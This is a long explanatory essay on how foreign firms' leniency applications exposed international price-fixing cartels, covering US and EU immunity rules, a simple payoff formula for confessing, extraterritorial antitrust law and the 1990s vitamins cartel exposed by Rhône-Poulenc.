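# International cartels exposed by foreign firms seeking leniency abroad

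## Cartels, leniency and the decision to confess

A cartel is a secret agreement among competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide customers. International cartels operate in many countries at once. From the late 1990s, a series of very large ones, in vitamins, memory chips, air freight, LCD panels and car parts, collapsed after a member confessed. Often that member was based in Europe or Asia. It took its evidence to the US government or to the European Commission, the EU body that investigates and fines cartels, and the authorities used it against the other members. Confessing was worthwhile because of leniency, a policy that spares or reduces punishment for a cartel member that confesses and cooperates.

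The same history bears on the newer question of whether the companies that train the most capable AI models would admit to an international body that they had broken an agreement on AI development. Answering it requires first understanding why companies confessed to price-fixing. They did so largely because they expected lower penalties if they confessed than if they stayed silent and risked being caught.

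### Why cartels stay hidden

Suppose three firms each sell an industrial chemical at $10 a kilo. If only one raises its price to $12, its customers will switch to the other two, but if all three agree to charge $12, customers have no cheaper supplier and are overcharged $2 a kilo. The firms can also overcharge by deciding in advance who will win each contract, or by agreeing not to compete for one another's customers.

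To outsiders, the $12 price looks like any other. Raw materials may have become more expensive, and sellers who watch each other often change prices together without any agreement. Cartel members also take precautions against being caught. Hammond (2000), in *Fighting Cartels*, described how members of a cartel in lysine, a feed additive, set up bogus trade association meetings, created false documents and staggered their arrival times. Investigators had tapes of those meetings, in which members laughed at the idea of being caught. Hammond was then director of criminal enforcement at the Antitrust Division, the part of the US Department of Justice (DOJ) that prosecutes cartels as crimes.

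Cartel members can hardly avoid leaving traces, because they have to meet, agree on figures and check that nobody is undercutting. Their files therefore hold evidence that investigators lack. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022) rates notes of a cartel meeting as more valuable than travel records that show who attended. In a speech published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2004), the head of the Antitrust Division said that insiders' help was often the only way to crack a cartel. He added that leniency had exposed more international cartels than the Division's search warrants, secret recordings and FBI interrogations combined. He had an interest in promoting the leniency program, and his comparison covers only the cartels that came to light, since undetected ones cannot be counted directly.

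### What immunity buys in the United States

Immunity is full leniency, and normally only the first firm to qualify gets it. American usage is looser. *The Evolution of Criminal Antitrust Enforcement Over the Last Two Decades* (Hammond, 2010) uses "immunity", "leniency" and "amnesty" as synonyms, and older US texts mostly use "amnesty". The current US policy is based on a 1993 revision, and its rules are in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of the manual for federal prosecutors. A firm that meets them is not criminally charged for the cartel, so it pays no criminal fine.

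A firm can qualify for immunity from the Division in two ways. Type A is open only before the Division has begun an investigation, and only if nobody else has told it about the cartel. Type B is for firms that miss Type A, for instance because an investigation is already under way. For Type B, the applicant must be the first to qualify, the Division must still lack evidence likely to convict the applicant, and the Division must judge that immunity would not be unfair to others. Under either type, the firm must confess as a company, cooperate throughout and use its best efforts to compensate victims. It must not have coerced anyone into the cartel, and it must clearly not have been the leader or originator.

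Type A and Type B leniency differ most in how they treat individuals. Under Type A, current directors, officers and employees who cooperate escape charges along with the firm. Under Type B, the Division decides whether to protect them. This matters because price-fixing in the United States carries up to ten years in prison. An employer can quietly reimburse a fine, and the Division's head remarked in 2004 that defendants routinely offered to pay large fines to avoid jail but never offered to go to jail to avoid a fine.

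Since April 2022, firms seeking leniency from the U.S. Department of Justice (DOJ) have had to report promptly after discovering the offence, a requirement announced in the department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers*. A firm that discovers its own cartel and waits to see how the risk develops may no longer qualify when it applies. The Antitrust Division was the only part of DOJ to keep separate rules when the department adopted a common policy on corporate self-reporting in March 2026, according to Sidley's *U.S. DOJ Implements Uniform Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Framework* (2026).

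A firm with immunity can still be sued by the cartel's customers for compensation, known as follow-on damages, once the cartel comes to light. In the United States these damages can be three times the loss. Cartel members are also jointly liable, so a claimant may collect the whole cartel's damages from any one of them. A firm with a tenth of the cartel's sales could in principle owe three times the overcharge on all of them. The Division said in its 2004 speech that it often heard that firms had not applied for leniency for this reason.

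In 2004, Congress passed the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act, which reduced the damages a successful leniency applicant can owe. The act, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, limits them to the actual loss on the applicant's own sales, instead of triple the loss on all the cartel's sales. In return, the firm must give claimants a full account of the facts and every relevant document it holds anywhere in the world, and do its best to make its staff available for interviews and testimony. The limit does not apply when a US state sues for its own losses.

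A judge decides whether the cooperation was satisfactory, and Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025) found that courts had never precisely defined the standard. A firm therefore cannot be certain of the discount when it confesses. The law originally had an expiry date, which Congress removed in 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice had supported removing it, arguing that exposure to civil claims can deter firms from reporting crimes.

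### What immunity buys in the European Union

The Commission can fine firms but cannot imprison anyone, so EU immunity means immunity from a fine. Gentile, Reims and Petrov, in *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases*, put the maximum fine at 10 percent of a firm's revenue in the preceding business year. By the Commission's count in October 2022, immunity had saved firms about €10 billion under the rules in force since 2006, while the Commission had imposed €15 billion in fines.

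To qualify for immunity, a firm must be the first to bring evidence that lets the Commission carry out a targeted inspection or prove the infringement. It must also keep its application secret. The Commission has withdrawn conditional immunity only once, from the tobacco firm Deltafina, which had told its partners it had applied. Firms that coerced others are ineligible here too, though the Commission has never rejected an applicant for that reason.

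Firms that apply to the European Commission after the first can still have their fines reduced. The Commission's *Leniency* page sets out reductions of 30 to 50 percent for the next firm with significant new evidence, 20 to 30 percent for the one after, and up to 20 percent for any others.

Customers can still sue a firm that has received EU immunity, and the firm gets no equivalent of the American cut from triple to single damages. However, claimants cannot obtain its confession through European courts, and it is liable mainly to its own direct and indirect customers. Other victims can claim from it only if they cannot get full compensation from the other cartel members. Gibson Dunn (2022) reported that by late 2022 the Commission was considering whether to shield immunity recipients from follow-on claims altogether, to attract more applicants. EU competition law does not punish individuals,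 but some member states do, and those states must spare an immunity applicant's cooperating employees.

### The decision as a formula

A firm that has discovered its own cartel can weigh these things against each other. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| G | further profit from staying silent | 60 |
| D1 | damages paid after confessing | 50 |
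| F | fine | 200 |
| D3 | damages without leniency | 150 |
| J | value executives put on avoiding prison | 40 |
| p | chance of exposure, including exposure by a partner | unknown |

Confession costs D1 for certain. Silence brings in G, and with probability p it costs the fine, the larger damages and prison. Silence is therefore worth G − p(F + D3 + J), against −D1 for confession, and it pays if

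G + D1 > p(F + D3 + J).

With these figures, the left side is 110 and the bracket on the right is 390, so staying silent is better for the firm than confessing only while p is below 110/390, or about 28 percent. The firm expects to lose money by staying silent once p exceeds roughly 15 percent (60/390), but until p reaches 28 percent it stays silent because confessing would cost more.

The 2004 law lowers D1. If the confessing firm had to pay triple damages like the other firms, D1 would be 150, and confession would become the better choice only when the risk of exposure reached 210/390, about 54 percent. On these numbers, the law nearly halves that threshold. Doubt about whether the judge will grant the discount offsets part of the reduction. A firm that sees a one-in-five chance of losing the discount should set D1 at 70, which puts the threshold at 33 percent.

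For a firm that faces only the Commission, J drops out, and D3 is 50 if European customers recover their loss once. The threshold becomes 110/250, or 44 percent. Fines can make up for the missing prison term, but only if they are heavier than in this example.

The formula is crude in places. It counts the executives' fear of prison as a loss to the firm. This is reasonable if the guilty executives have a say in the decision, but much less so if a new board decides without them. The formula also assumes that the firm collects all of G before anyone finds out. Finally, the firm has to guess p. Its lawyers can estimate the fine and the damages from its sales, but its accounts don't show how likely it is that somebody will talk.

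### How one partner's fear becomes the other's

Partners are the most volatile part of p. Say the authorities have a 15 percent chance of finding a two-firm cartel unaided, and the first firm puts the chance that its partner will confess at r. Then

p = 1 − 0.85(1 − r).

If the firm trusts its partner completely, r is zero, p is 15 percent, and the firm does better to stay silent. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the partner will go to the authorities, p is 32 percent and it should confess. Confessing becomes the better choice once r exceeds about 16 percent.

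The partner can make the same calculation. Suppose it learns that the first firm has become nervous and now sees that one-in-five risk. It can infer that the first firm has good reason to confess, so the partner's own r, which may have been close to zero, jumps, and so does its p. The partner then has reason to confess quickly, and the first firm can foresee this. Both now face a much higher chance of exposure than they did a week earlier, although no investigator has learned anything new.

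The more members a cartel has, the greater the risk that one of them will confess. In a cartel of five, each firm has four partners. If each partner has a 5 percent chance of confessing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will confess is about 19 percent. Hammond told his audience in 2000 to imagine five members at an emergency meeting with one chair empty. The absent member may have missed his plane or may be talking to prosecutors, and the other four risk losing leniency if they wait to find out. In the United States, the second firm to come forward is open to full prosecution along with its guilty executives, and Hammond said that firms had on several occasions missed being first by a matter of hours.

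The European reductions for latecomers, by contrast, weaken the incentive to confess first. A firm that counts on a 50 percent cut if a partner confesses before it does can enter F as 100 instead of 200, which raises the threshold in the Commission-only example from 44 to 73 percent. Expecting a large cut is reasonable, since by September 2022 about three-quarters of the firms in the first reduction band had received 40 percent or more. The reductions bring the Commission more evidence against the remaining members, but they also ease the panic that drives the first firm to confess.

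All this assumes that the first place is still free when a firm decides to confess. Both authorities let the firm find out early. It can ask for a marker, which holds its place in line while it gathers evidence. In Brussels, a lawyer may ask without naming the client whether immunity is available, but must first promise that the client will apply at once if it is.

A firm's own employees can also report the cartel before the firm does. An executive can seek leniency alone, and PYMNTS's *Race to Report* (2026) describes a new program at DOJ's Antitrust Division that offers money for reports of antitrust crimes. According to an article on Mondaq, the first award was $1 million and came six months after the program began. Every employee who knows about the cartel might now expose it, which raises p.

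### Why confess to a foreign government?

Hammond reported in 2000 that foreign firms had sought and obtained US immunity in international cases almost as often as American ones. US prosecutors are a less obvious threat to these firms than to an American firm with American executives. A company based in Paris or Osaka can keep its files and guilty managers at home, so one might expect it to enter a low p, a doubtful F and no J in the formula. The French company Rhône-Poulenc nevertheless sought and obtained immunity, and its evidence broke open the vitamins cartel. Its culpable executives lived outside the United States, and the extradition treaty with France did not cover antitrust offences.

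Hammond inferred that the company had mainly wanted to avoid a conviction and a heavy fine. The formula allows for that, since setting J to zero moves the threshold in the first example only from 28 to 31 percent. But he was a prosecutor guessing at a defendant's motives, and even if he was right, Rhône-Poulenc must also have believed that a government across the Atlantic could learn of meetings held elsewhere, impose a fine and collect it. His guess doesn't explain why the company believed this strongly enough to hand over the proof.

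## US law reaches abroad and early leniency draws few firms, 1945 to 1993

For half a century before Rhône-Poulenc confessed, American courts had claimed the power to punish price-fixing abroad. The claim goes back to an aluminium cartel of the 1930s. In 1931 six producers, two from Germany and one each from France, Switzerland, Britain and Canada, set up a Swiss company called the Alliance. It gave each member a production quota and offered to buy, at a set price, any part of the quota the member could not sell. At first, metal sent to the United States did not count towards the quotas. In 1936 the members agreed that it would count, and that any firm exceeding its quota would pay a royalty, which the Alliance would divide among the members.

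### The Alcoa judgment

The US government challenged the cartel as part of a larger suit against Alcoa, the dominant American producer. Aluminium Limited, the cartel's Canadian member, had largely the same big shareholders as Alcoa. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, cleared Alcoa of joining the cartel but ruled against Aluminium Limited. It held that an agreement made abroad broke US antitrust law if its members intended to affect imports into the United States and did affect them. This was an early version of the effects test, which lets a state punish conduct abroad that has sufficient effects in its own market.

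The judges concluded that US law did not cover conduct abroad that affected America unintentionally. Almost any cut in European supply might be felt in America, and they thought Congress could not have wanted the international complications of punishing every one. They also assumed, without deciding the point, that the law did not cover conduct that was intended to affect America but had no effect there.

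Proving an effect was hard. Imports had risen from an average of about 15 million pounds a year in 1932–35 to about 33 million between 1936 and early 1938, and the trial judge apparently took this to mean that the cartel had done no material harm. But American production had grown faster, so imports had fallen from 15.6 to 12.6 percent of American production. The appeals court drew no conclusion from either comparison. It ruled that once the government had proved the intention, Aluminium Limited had to prove that imports had not suffered, so a foreign firm could lose without anyone having shown that Americans had paid more. Aluminium Limited failed to meet that burden, according to conclusions of law in the case published by the Department of Justice.

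### Why allies passed blocking laws

The Second Circuit expected other states to recognise such liability as a matter of course. Several American allies instead passed blocking laws, which stop evidence from leaving the country. Ontario acted first, in 1947, after a US grand jury demanded the records of Canadian paper companies. In 1976 Canada and Australia banned the release of evidence about uranium sales because an American company was suing over a uranium cartel that the Canadian government had helped organise.

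Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 allowed ministers to forbid firms to comply with foreign demands for documents. It also stopped British courts from enforcing triple damages and let British firms that had paid them sue to recover the part above the actual loss. That year, France made it a crime to send commercial information abroad as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through treaty channels.

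These governments objected to the United States imposing its economic policy on conduct that was legal where it took place and that they had sometimes encouraged. They also saw triple damages as a punishment that private claimants should not be able to collect.

Blocking laws lowered p, the chance of exposure in the earlier formula, by keeping cartel members' files from foreign courts and officials. Britain's law could also lower the damages. But most of these laws targeted foreign demands for files, so a firm could still volunteer its own. Blocking laws therefore made such a firm more valuable to American prosecutors. The French law was worded broadly enough to cover volunteers too. It was in force when Rhône-Poulenc confessed, though France had hardly ever enforced it.

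### The 1982 act, clause by clause

Congress tried to settle how far US law reaches abroad in the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 (FTAIA). By then the question had come up repeatedly for 90 years without a consistent answer, according to McIntyre's *The FTAIA's "Domestic Effects" Exception*. The act appears in the U.S. Code (2024) as *Conduct involving trade or commerce with foreign nations* and consists of a general rule and an exception.

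Under the general rule of the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act (FTAIA), US antitrust law does not apply to conduct involving foreign trade other than imports. Suppose two Asian firms agree in Seoul on the price of an electronic part. If they sell it to a buyer in Ohio, the sale is an import and the FTAIA does not protect them. If they sell it to a factory in Taiwan, the general rule protects them unless the Act's exception applies.

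The exception has two conditions, and the conduct must meet both:

1. It must have a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on one of two kinds of trade. The first is trade within the United States or imports into it. The second is the export trade of somebody who exports from the United States.
2. That effect must itself give rise to a claim under US antitrust law.

A closing sentence provides that if harm to exports is the only ground for applying US law, the law covers only injury to export business in the United States.

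If the Taiwanese factory builds the part into computers and ships them to Ohio, the higher price may reach American buyers. The act leaves the courts to decide whether that effect is direct enough and who may claim for it, and they have argued about both points ever since. For conduct it covers, the act also replaced the test of what the cartel intended with a test of what it could reasonably have foreseen.

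### Wood Pulp and Hartford Fire

The European Community reached a similar position on different grounds. In 1984 the Commission fined wood pulp producers based outside the Community, most of them in Finland, Sweden, Canada and the United States, for coordinating the prices they charged European customers. The producers argued that the Community had no jurisdiction over them. In its 1988 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the European Court of Justice distinguished making a cartel agreement from implementing it, and held that jurisdiction depended on where the agreement was implemented. It reasoned that firms could otherwise escape Community law by meeting elsewhere. The producers had implemented their agreement in the Community by selling there at the agreed prices, whether directly or through agents and subsidiaries.

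This implementation test covers most of what the effects test covers. The clearest difference is a cartel whose members agree not to sell in Europe. European buyers would suffer, but it is harder to say that the members implemented their agreement there.

In 1993, however, the same court annulled most of the Commission's findings, because the producers' parallel prices had a plausible innocent explanation. The Commission had jurisdiction over the firms but lacked the kind of evidence that an insider might have supplied.

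In June 1993, the US Supreme Court again considered how far US antitrust law reaches abroad, in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California*. A group of states and private claimants had accused London reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, of conspiring to make American insurers drop certain kinds of liability cover. The reinsurers answered that British law allowed what they had done. The court let the claims proceed by five votes to four. It reasoned that the reinsurers had allegedly intended and produced a substantial effect in the United States, and that they could have obeyed both countries' laws because British law did not require anything US law forbade. The dissenting justices thought US law should not have applied because Britain had a stronger interest in regulating its own insurance market.

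*Hartford Fire* was a civil case, and an American court first extended its reasoning to a criminal prosecution in 1997. But by the summer of 1993, a foreign firm selling in both markets could hardly assume that holding its meetings at home put them beyond the law.

### Stanley Adams and the crime of telling Brussels

In 1973 the European Commission obtained inside evidence against a foreign firm, and the man who supplied it went to jail. Stanley Adams, a Maltese national, was a manager at the drug and vitamin maker Hoffmann-La Roche in Basel. On 25 February he wrote to the European competition commissioner about practices he believed broke the law. *The Price of Whistle blowing* (Fabri 2012) reprints parts of the letter, in which Adams said he was acting from a sense of duty and wanted no compensation. He asked the Commission not to connect his name with the matter. By July he had sent it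 copies of many internal papers, including 14 management notes and a letter from Roche's chairman to its directors.

The Commission fined Roche 300,000 units of account (about 1.1 million German marks) in 1976. Donnez (1980) explained in a *Report drawn up on behalf of the Legal Affairs Committee* of the European Parliament that Roche had used contracts and loyalty rebates to tie vitamin buyers to itself. The offence was one firm's abuse of a dominant position, although Fabri calls the scheme a cartel. Roche was not convicted of leading a vitamins cartel until 1999.

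The European Court of Justice (1985), in *Stanley George Adams v Commission*, Case 145/83, set out how Roche identified Adams as the Commission's source. In October 1974 Commission officials visited Roche's offices in Paris and Brussels, hoping to find the same papers Adams had given them. The staff denied knowing about the papers. The officials then handed over copies from which they had removed marks that might reveal the source, and Roche confirmed that the papers were genuine.

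In November a lawyer for Roche came to Brussels and told Commission officials that if they named their informant, Roche would cooperate with the investigation and would not seek his prosecution for economic espionage. The officials refused and dismissed the threat of prosecution as a bluff. They did not tell Adams, who had left Roche and moved to Italy. The lawyer concluded from the copies that Adams was the main suspect and filed a criminal complaint in December.

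Swiss police arrested Adams on 31 December as he crossed the border with his family. They held him in solitary confinement and questioned his wife, who killed herself on 10 January. He remained in custody until 21 March 1975. The following year a Basel court convicted him in his absence and gave him a one-year suspended sentence, and his appeals failed.

Adams sued the Commission in 1983. The European Court of Justice held that the Commission's duty to protect his identity had continued after he left Roche, and it called the handover of the copies imprudent. But it held the Commission liable because officials knew of the danger to him after the lawyer's visit and did not do everything they could to warn him. They had not even tried to find him, although his first letter mentioned plans for a business near Rome.

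The court then halved his damages because Adams had not warned the Commission that the papers could identify him or asked how it would use them, and had gone back to Switzerland without making inquiries. Fabri objects that an informant has no right to follow a confidential investigation. That answers the criticism that Adams did not keep himself informed, but it does not excuse him for failing to warn the Commission about the papers, since he knew better than the officials did which people at Roche had received them.

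Adams's espionage conviction rested on Article 273 of the Swiss penal code, which came from a wartime decree of 1914. Donnez traced the decree to the German government's attempts to find its citizens' Swiss bank accounts. In 1947 the Swiss Federal Court held that harming a private company's interests in this way could be an attack on the national economy. Yet in 1972 Switzerland had signed a trade agreement with the Community that treated abuse of a dominant position as incompatible with its terms and required each side to supply relevant information about such abuse. The Swiss courts still convicted Adams, though Donnez doubted that Roche could have a legitimate interest in hiding such practices.

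Roche itself started the case against Adams, but a firm that confesses abroad would hardly report its own staff. Its cartel partners might report them, because notes of a cartel meeting contain the partners' secrets too. The firm's consent to the disclosure may not protect its employees either, if the home state regards itself as the victim.

This risk makes confession less attractive. If executives were certain of prison at home and feared it as much as prison in America, the left side of the formula would increase by 40. In the first example, confession would then become the better choice at a 38 percent risk of exposure, up from 28 percent.

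### The 1978 leniency program

The Antitrust Division began offering immunity in 1978 and received about one application a year. Pate (2004), in *International Anti-Cartel Enforcement*, blamed the design of the program. The Division had no written policy, promised only "serious consideration" to a firm that confessed before an investigation began, and could still prosecute it. Immunity was unavailable once an investigation had started, but a company's lawyers often discovered the cartel only because a subpoena had prompted them to look. According to Hammond, no application under this program exposed an international cartel or a large domestic one.

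The formula shows how much discretion could matter. Successful applicants still owed triple damages at the time, so the threshold in the earlier example was 54 percent even with immunity certain. If a firm saw only an even chance of immunity, half the fine and half the cost of prison would be added to its expected cost of confessing, raising its threshold to about 85 percent.

Weak penalties may have mattered as much. That example assumes a fine of $200 million, but as late as fiscal year 1991 the largest corporate fine for a single antitrust charge was $2 million. With a $2 million fine and the other figures unchanged, confession costs $150 million and silence costs $132 million even if exposure is certain, so no leniency policy could have persuaded the firm to confess. Foreign firms had even less to fear. *A Review of Recent Cases and Developments in the Antitrust Division's Criminal Enforcement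 Program* (Hammond 2002) reports that the Division brought no case against a foreign firm or foreign national from fiscal year 1987 to 1990. The two foreign-based companies it charged in fiscal year 1991 had taken part in domestic conspiracies.

### The changes of August 1993

In August 1993 the Division replaced this program with the Type A and Type B rules. The new rules made immunity automatic for a firm that qualified before an investigation and possible after one had begun. Under Type A, immunity also covered cooperating staff.

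Prosecutors disliked giving up their discretion. Hammond (2000) admitted that they had let go several firms they would much rather have prosecuted. He thought this was necessary because firms were more likely to come forward when they were more certain of being accepted for leniency.

Pate reported that applications rose from about one a year to an average of about two a month by 2004. Hammond had reported a more than tenfold increase by 2000, and in 2010 he put it at nearly twentyfold. Both officials were promoting the program and gave rounded figures, but the increase is too large for rounding to explain.

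It is less clear how much of the surge in applications the new rules caused. Hammond said that lawyers and companies took some time to trust the policy, and he dated the surge to the five years before his 2000 speech. Fines also grew in that period. The record was below $3 million when the Division revised the policy, and in 1996 the American food processor Archer Daniels Midland paid $100 million for its part in two international cartels. A firm deciding whether to confess in the late 1990s therefore had both a more reliable promise of immunity and a far larger fine to avoid, and the application figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

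## The vitamins cartel, 1990 to 2001

By the spring of 1999 the Antitrust Division had shown in three cases that it could punish worldwide cartels. Archer Daniels Midland received a $100 million fine in 1996 for fixing the prices of lysine and citric acid. Roche admitted its part in the citric acid cartel in 1997, paid $14 million and promised to help investigators. Two makers of graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in furnaces, then agreed to even larger fines. *U.S. Outlines How Makers of Vitamins Fixed Global Prices* (Labaton and Barboza, 1999) reports fines of $135 million for SGL Carbon of Germany and $110 million for UCAR International of the United States. Ajinomoto, a Japanese member of the lysine cartel, had confessed to the European Commission in July 1996, just after Brussels adopted its first leniency rules and shortly before American prosecutors charged several of the cartel's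 members.

The vitamins cartel, led by Roche, was larger than any of these. In *The Great Global Vitamins Conspiracy*, Connor (2006), an economist at Purdue University, describes 16 linked cartels with 21 members. According to Connor, the vitamins cartel was so profitable that Roche set up the citric acid cartel in 1991 to repeat the success. Around 1990, Roche had on average 46 percent of the world market for the main vitamins, BASF of Germany had 18 percent and Rhône-Poulenc had 8 percent.

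### Running an industry by annual budget

The fullest official account is the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 November 2001* (2003), which draws on the cartel's members' own papers. Prices of vitamins A and E had fallen in the late 1980s, and in September 1989 managers from Roche, BASF and Rhône-Poulenc met in Zurich for two days to stop the fall. On the first day they estimated the size of the market and divided it according to each firm's 1988 sales. On the second day their division heads joined them, approved the quotas and assured one another they would keep to them. The firms' maxim was "price before volume", and from then on each could grow only as fast as the market did.

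Each August the heads of marketing prepared what they called the budget. The firms phoned their sales figures to Roche, which presented them in tables at a meeting in a hotel in or near Basel. The managers forecast the next year's demand and converted each firm's percentage share into tonnes for the world, each region and each country. The division heads then reviewed the previous year's results. Product managers met every quarter to compare sales with quotas, and European managers phoned each other weekly about prices and individual customers. A firm selling more than its quota had to slow its sales. If it was still well over its quota at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the firms that had fallen short.

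The members usually raised prices by 5 percent at a time, often from 1 April. One firm, normally Roche, announced the increase in a trade journal or to its main customers, and the others followed. If challenged, they could say they were just following the market leader. Between 1990 and 1998 the average European price of vitamin A rose from 38.80 to 54.50 ecus a kilo, and that of vitamin E from 18.60 to 31.10. (The ecu became the euro at par in 1999.) A fire that badly damaged Rhône-Poulenc's vitamin E factory in December 1990 also contributed to the increases, and the members used the shortage to raise the price of vitamin A as well.

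The three European firms also needed the cooperation of Eisai, a Japanese maker of vitamin E that could have undercut them. In January 1991 their executives travelled to Japan, where Eisai met each firm separately for 20 minutes, in what it later called courtesy calls. Eisai then invited all three to a restaurant, where they discussed how to keep the market "orderly". After that, only Roche dealt with Eisai directly, passing messages between it and the other two.

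Roche and BASF extended the same system to other vitamins. They worked out a quota of 13.5 percent of the vitamin B2 market for the Japanese firm Takeda before it had agreed to join, and somebody at BASF wrote beside the figure, "If they go higher war ?" The table shows the cartels that the European Commission identified. "Merck" in the table refers to the German company.

| Product | Members | Years |
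|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A | Roche, BASF, Rhône-Poulenc | 1989–99 |
| Vitamin E | Roche, BASF, Rhône-Poulenc, Eisai | 1989–99 |
| Vitamin B1 | Roche, BASF, Takeda | 1991–94 |
| Vitamin B2 | Roche, BASF, Takeda | 1991–95 |
| Vitamin B5 | Roche, BASF, Daiichi | 1991–99 |
| Vitamin B6 | Roche, Takeda, Daiichi | 1991–94 |
| Folic acid | Roche, Takeda, Kongo, Sumika | 1991–94 |
| Vitamin C | Roche, BASF, Takeda, Merck | 1991–95 |
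| Vitamin D3 | Roche, BASF, Solvay, Rhône-Poulenc | 1994–98 |
| Biotin | Roche, BASF, Merck, Lonza, Sumitomo, Tanabe | 1991–94 |
| Beta-carotene | Roche, BASF | 1992–98 |
| Other carotenoids | Roche, BASF | 1993–98 |

Connor's count of 16 also includes vitamins B3, B4 and B12, as well as premixes, the blends that food and feed makers buy. Several of the cartels collapsed without action by prosecutors, partly because Chinese producers undercut them. The cartel held in vitamins A and E, which are harder to make.

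American prosecutors said that executives had orders to destroy their notes and could lose their jobs if anyone found out. Takeda headed its minutes of two 1993 meetings "Destroy after reading", but the Commission obtained both sets. Roche, BASF and Rhône-Poulenc also kept their quota tables, because they could hardly have enforced the quotas without them.

After premix companies in France complained that price increases were suspiciously uniform, French officials inspected Rhône-Poulenc's vitamin business, among others, in January 1993. They found no evidence of collusion, and neither had an inspection in 1991. According to Takeda's notes, Roche did not consider the inspections a problem. Rhône-Poulenc therefore had little reason to fear the French authorities.

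### From a false denial to a confession

The vitamins investigation grew out of the earlier food additive cases. After Roche pleaded guilty in the citric acid case in 1997, American investigators asked Kuno Sommer, its director of worldwide vitamins marketing, about price-fixing in vitamins. Sommer was helping to run the vitamins cartel at the time, but he told them that there was no such cartel and that he knew of no meetings about prices.

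Roche had promised to cooperate, but telling the truth could not have earned it immunity for vitamins, because the American policy excludes a cartel's leader. Roche could hope only for a lower fine, so the smaller members had more to gain from confessing.

In late 1997 the press reported that a grand jury, a panel of citizens that can demand documents and bring criminal charges, was investigating the vitamins industry. Roche said it was not aware of being a target, according to the Pink Sheet's *Anticompetitive vitamin producer practices subject of Justice Dept investigation*. The three European firms held their last joint meeting that November, in Basel. Rhône-Poulenc later told the Commission that the head of its animal and plant health business had visited BASF and Roche on 22 December to withdraw from the cartel.

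Within a month, however, senior managers at all three firms had resumed cooperating. They met only in pairs, and for more than a year they exchanged monthly sales figures from their homes. The commercial director of Rhône-Poulenc's animal nutrition subsidiary was involved. The last known exchange was in February 1999.

The grand jury demanded evidence from Roche's American subsidiary in May 1998. On 30 September prosecutors filed a sealed charge against Lonza, a Swiss maker of vitamin B3. They made the charge public only in March 1999, in the Department of Justice's *Swiss Company Agrees to Pay $10.5 Million Fine*. The next day they charged five executives over choline chloride, also called vitamin B4. Lonza and all five executives agreed to plead guilty and cooperate.

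Rhône-Poulenc had probably approached the Division by then. Labaton and Barboza wrote on 21 May that it had come forward three months earlier, which suggests February. If so, the pleas announced in March cannot have prompted the approach, although the company may have suspected that somebody was already talking to investigators. The Division's investigation had been open for more than a year, so Rhône-Poulenc could qualify only for Type B leniency, which did not automatically protect its executives.

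The public learned of the main cartel on 20 May 1999. In the Department of Justice's *F. Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF Agree to Pay Record Criminal Fines* (1999), Gary Spratling, then the Antitrust Division's head of criminal enforcement, said that information from the French firm Rhône-Poulenc was "what the Division needed to crack" the conspiracy. He also credited information from others. The investigation had been running since 1997, but Roche and BASF agreed to plead guilty within about three months of Rhône-Poulenc's approach.

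### The Hoechst merger as a motive

Labaton and Barboza, writing in the *New York Times*, cited unnamed lawyers who said Rhône-Poulenc had confessed largely because of its pending $22 billion merger with Hoechst, a German chemical company. The merger needed approval from antitrust officials in the United States and Europe.

The companies' plan explains the timing of the confession better than the grand jury does. The two companies announced the plan on 1 December 1998, two or three months before the confession. Rhône-Poulenc had known about the American investigation since late 1997, and its managers had responded by hiding the cartel better.

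A pending merger can also lower the threshold for confessing. If criminal charges during the merger review would have cost Rhône-Poulenc $100 million in delays or worse terms, adding this to the other costs of exposure in the first example would lower the threshold from 28 to 22 percent. This assumes that confessing would not itself endanger the merger, and it did not. The Commission cleared the merger in August 1999, and the companies completed it in December, forming Aventis.

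Rhône-Poulenc's merger with Hoechst may have given it another reason to worry, because officials reviewing a merger between two producers of the same vitamin might well have asked how they had set the price. Connor lists Hoechst as a cartel member too, with about 7 percent of world vitamin B12 production against Rhône-Poulenc's 62 percent. Hoechst Marion Roussel was one of seven vitamin makers that settled with American buyers in November 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *7 Vitamin Makers Settle Antitrust Suit for $1.18 Billion*.

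But another explanation fits the same dates. Rhône-Poulenc's head office may have believed that the firm had left the cartel in December 1997. If it discovered in early 1999 that its managers were still exchanging sales figures, that alone could have led it to approach the Division. The merger might have led to the discovery, since companies usually check for hidden liabilities before they merge, but this is a guess.

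The lawyers' claim therefore plausibly explains why Rhône-Poulenc confessed when it did. It is also compatible with Hammond's view that the company mainly feared a conviction and a heavy fine, because both would have done more damage during a merger. Without the American investigation, though, the merger would have given Rhône-Poulenc much less reason to confess. The lawyers' identities and interests are also unknown.

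### Penalties in the United States

Roche agreed to pay $500 million, then the largest criminal fine the Justice Department had ever obtained, and BASF agreed to pay $225 million. The ordinary maximum for a company was $10 million. Prosecutors could exceed it because American law also allows a fine of twice what the offenders gained or twice what their victims lost, and the Antitrust Division estimated that the cartel had affected more than $5 billion in American sales.

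Federal sentencing guidelines would have allowed fines of up to $1.3 billion for Roche and $300 million for BASF, according to Spratling. Roche paid about 38 percent of its maximum and BASF 75 percent, although Roche had led the cartel and one of its executives had lied to investigators. In September 1999, Takeda, Eisai and Daiichi agreed to pay a further $137 million in total.

Sommer pleaded guilty to price-fixing and to lying, and received four months in prison and a $100,000 fine. His superior, Roland Brönnimann, had headed Roche's vitamins division and sat on its executive committee. The Department of Justice (1999) announced in August that Brönnimann would serve five months and pay $150,000. The maximum prison term for price-fixing was then three years. Both men were Swiss citizens living in Switzerland who agreed to go to the United States for sentencing. In April 2000 the Department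 of Justice also charged Roche's former marketing director Andreas Hauri and executives of BASF.

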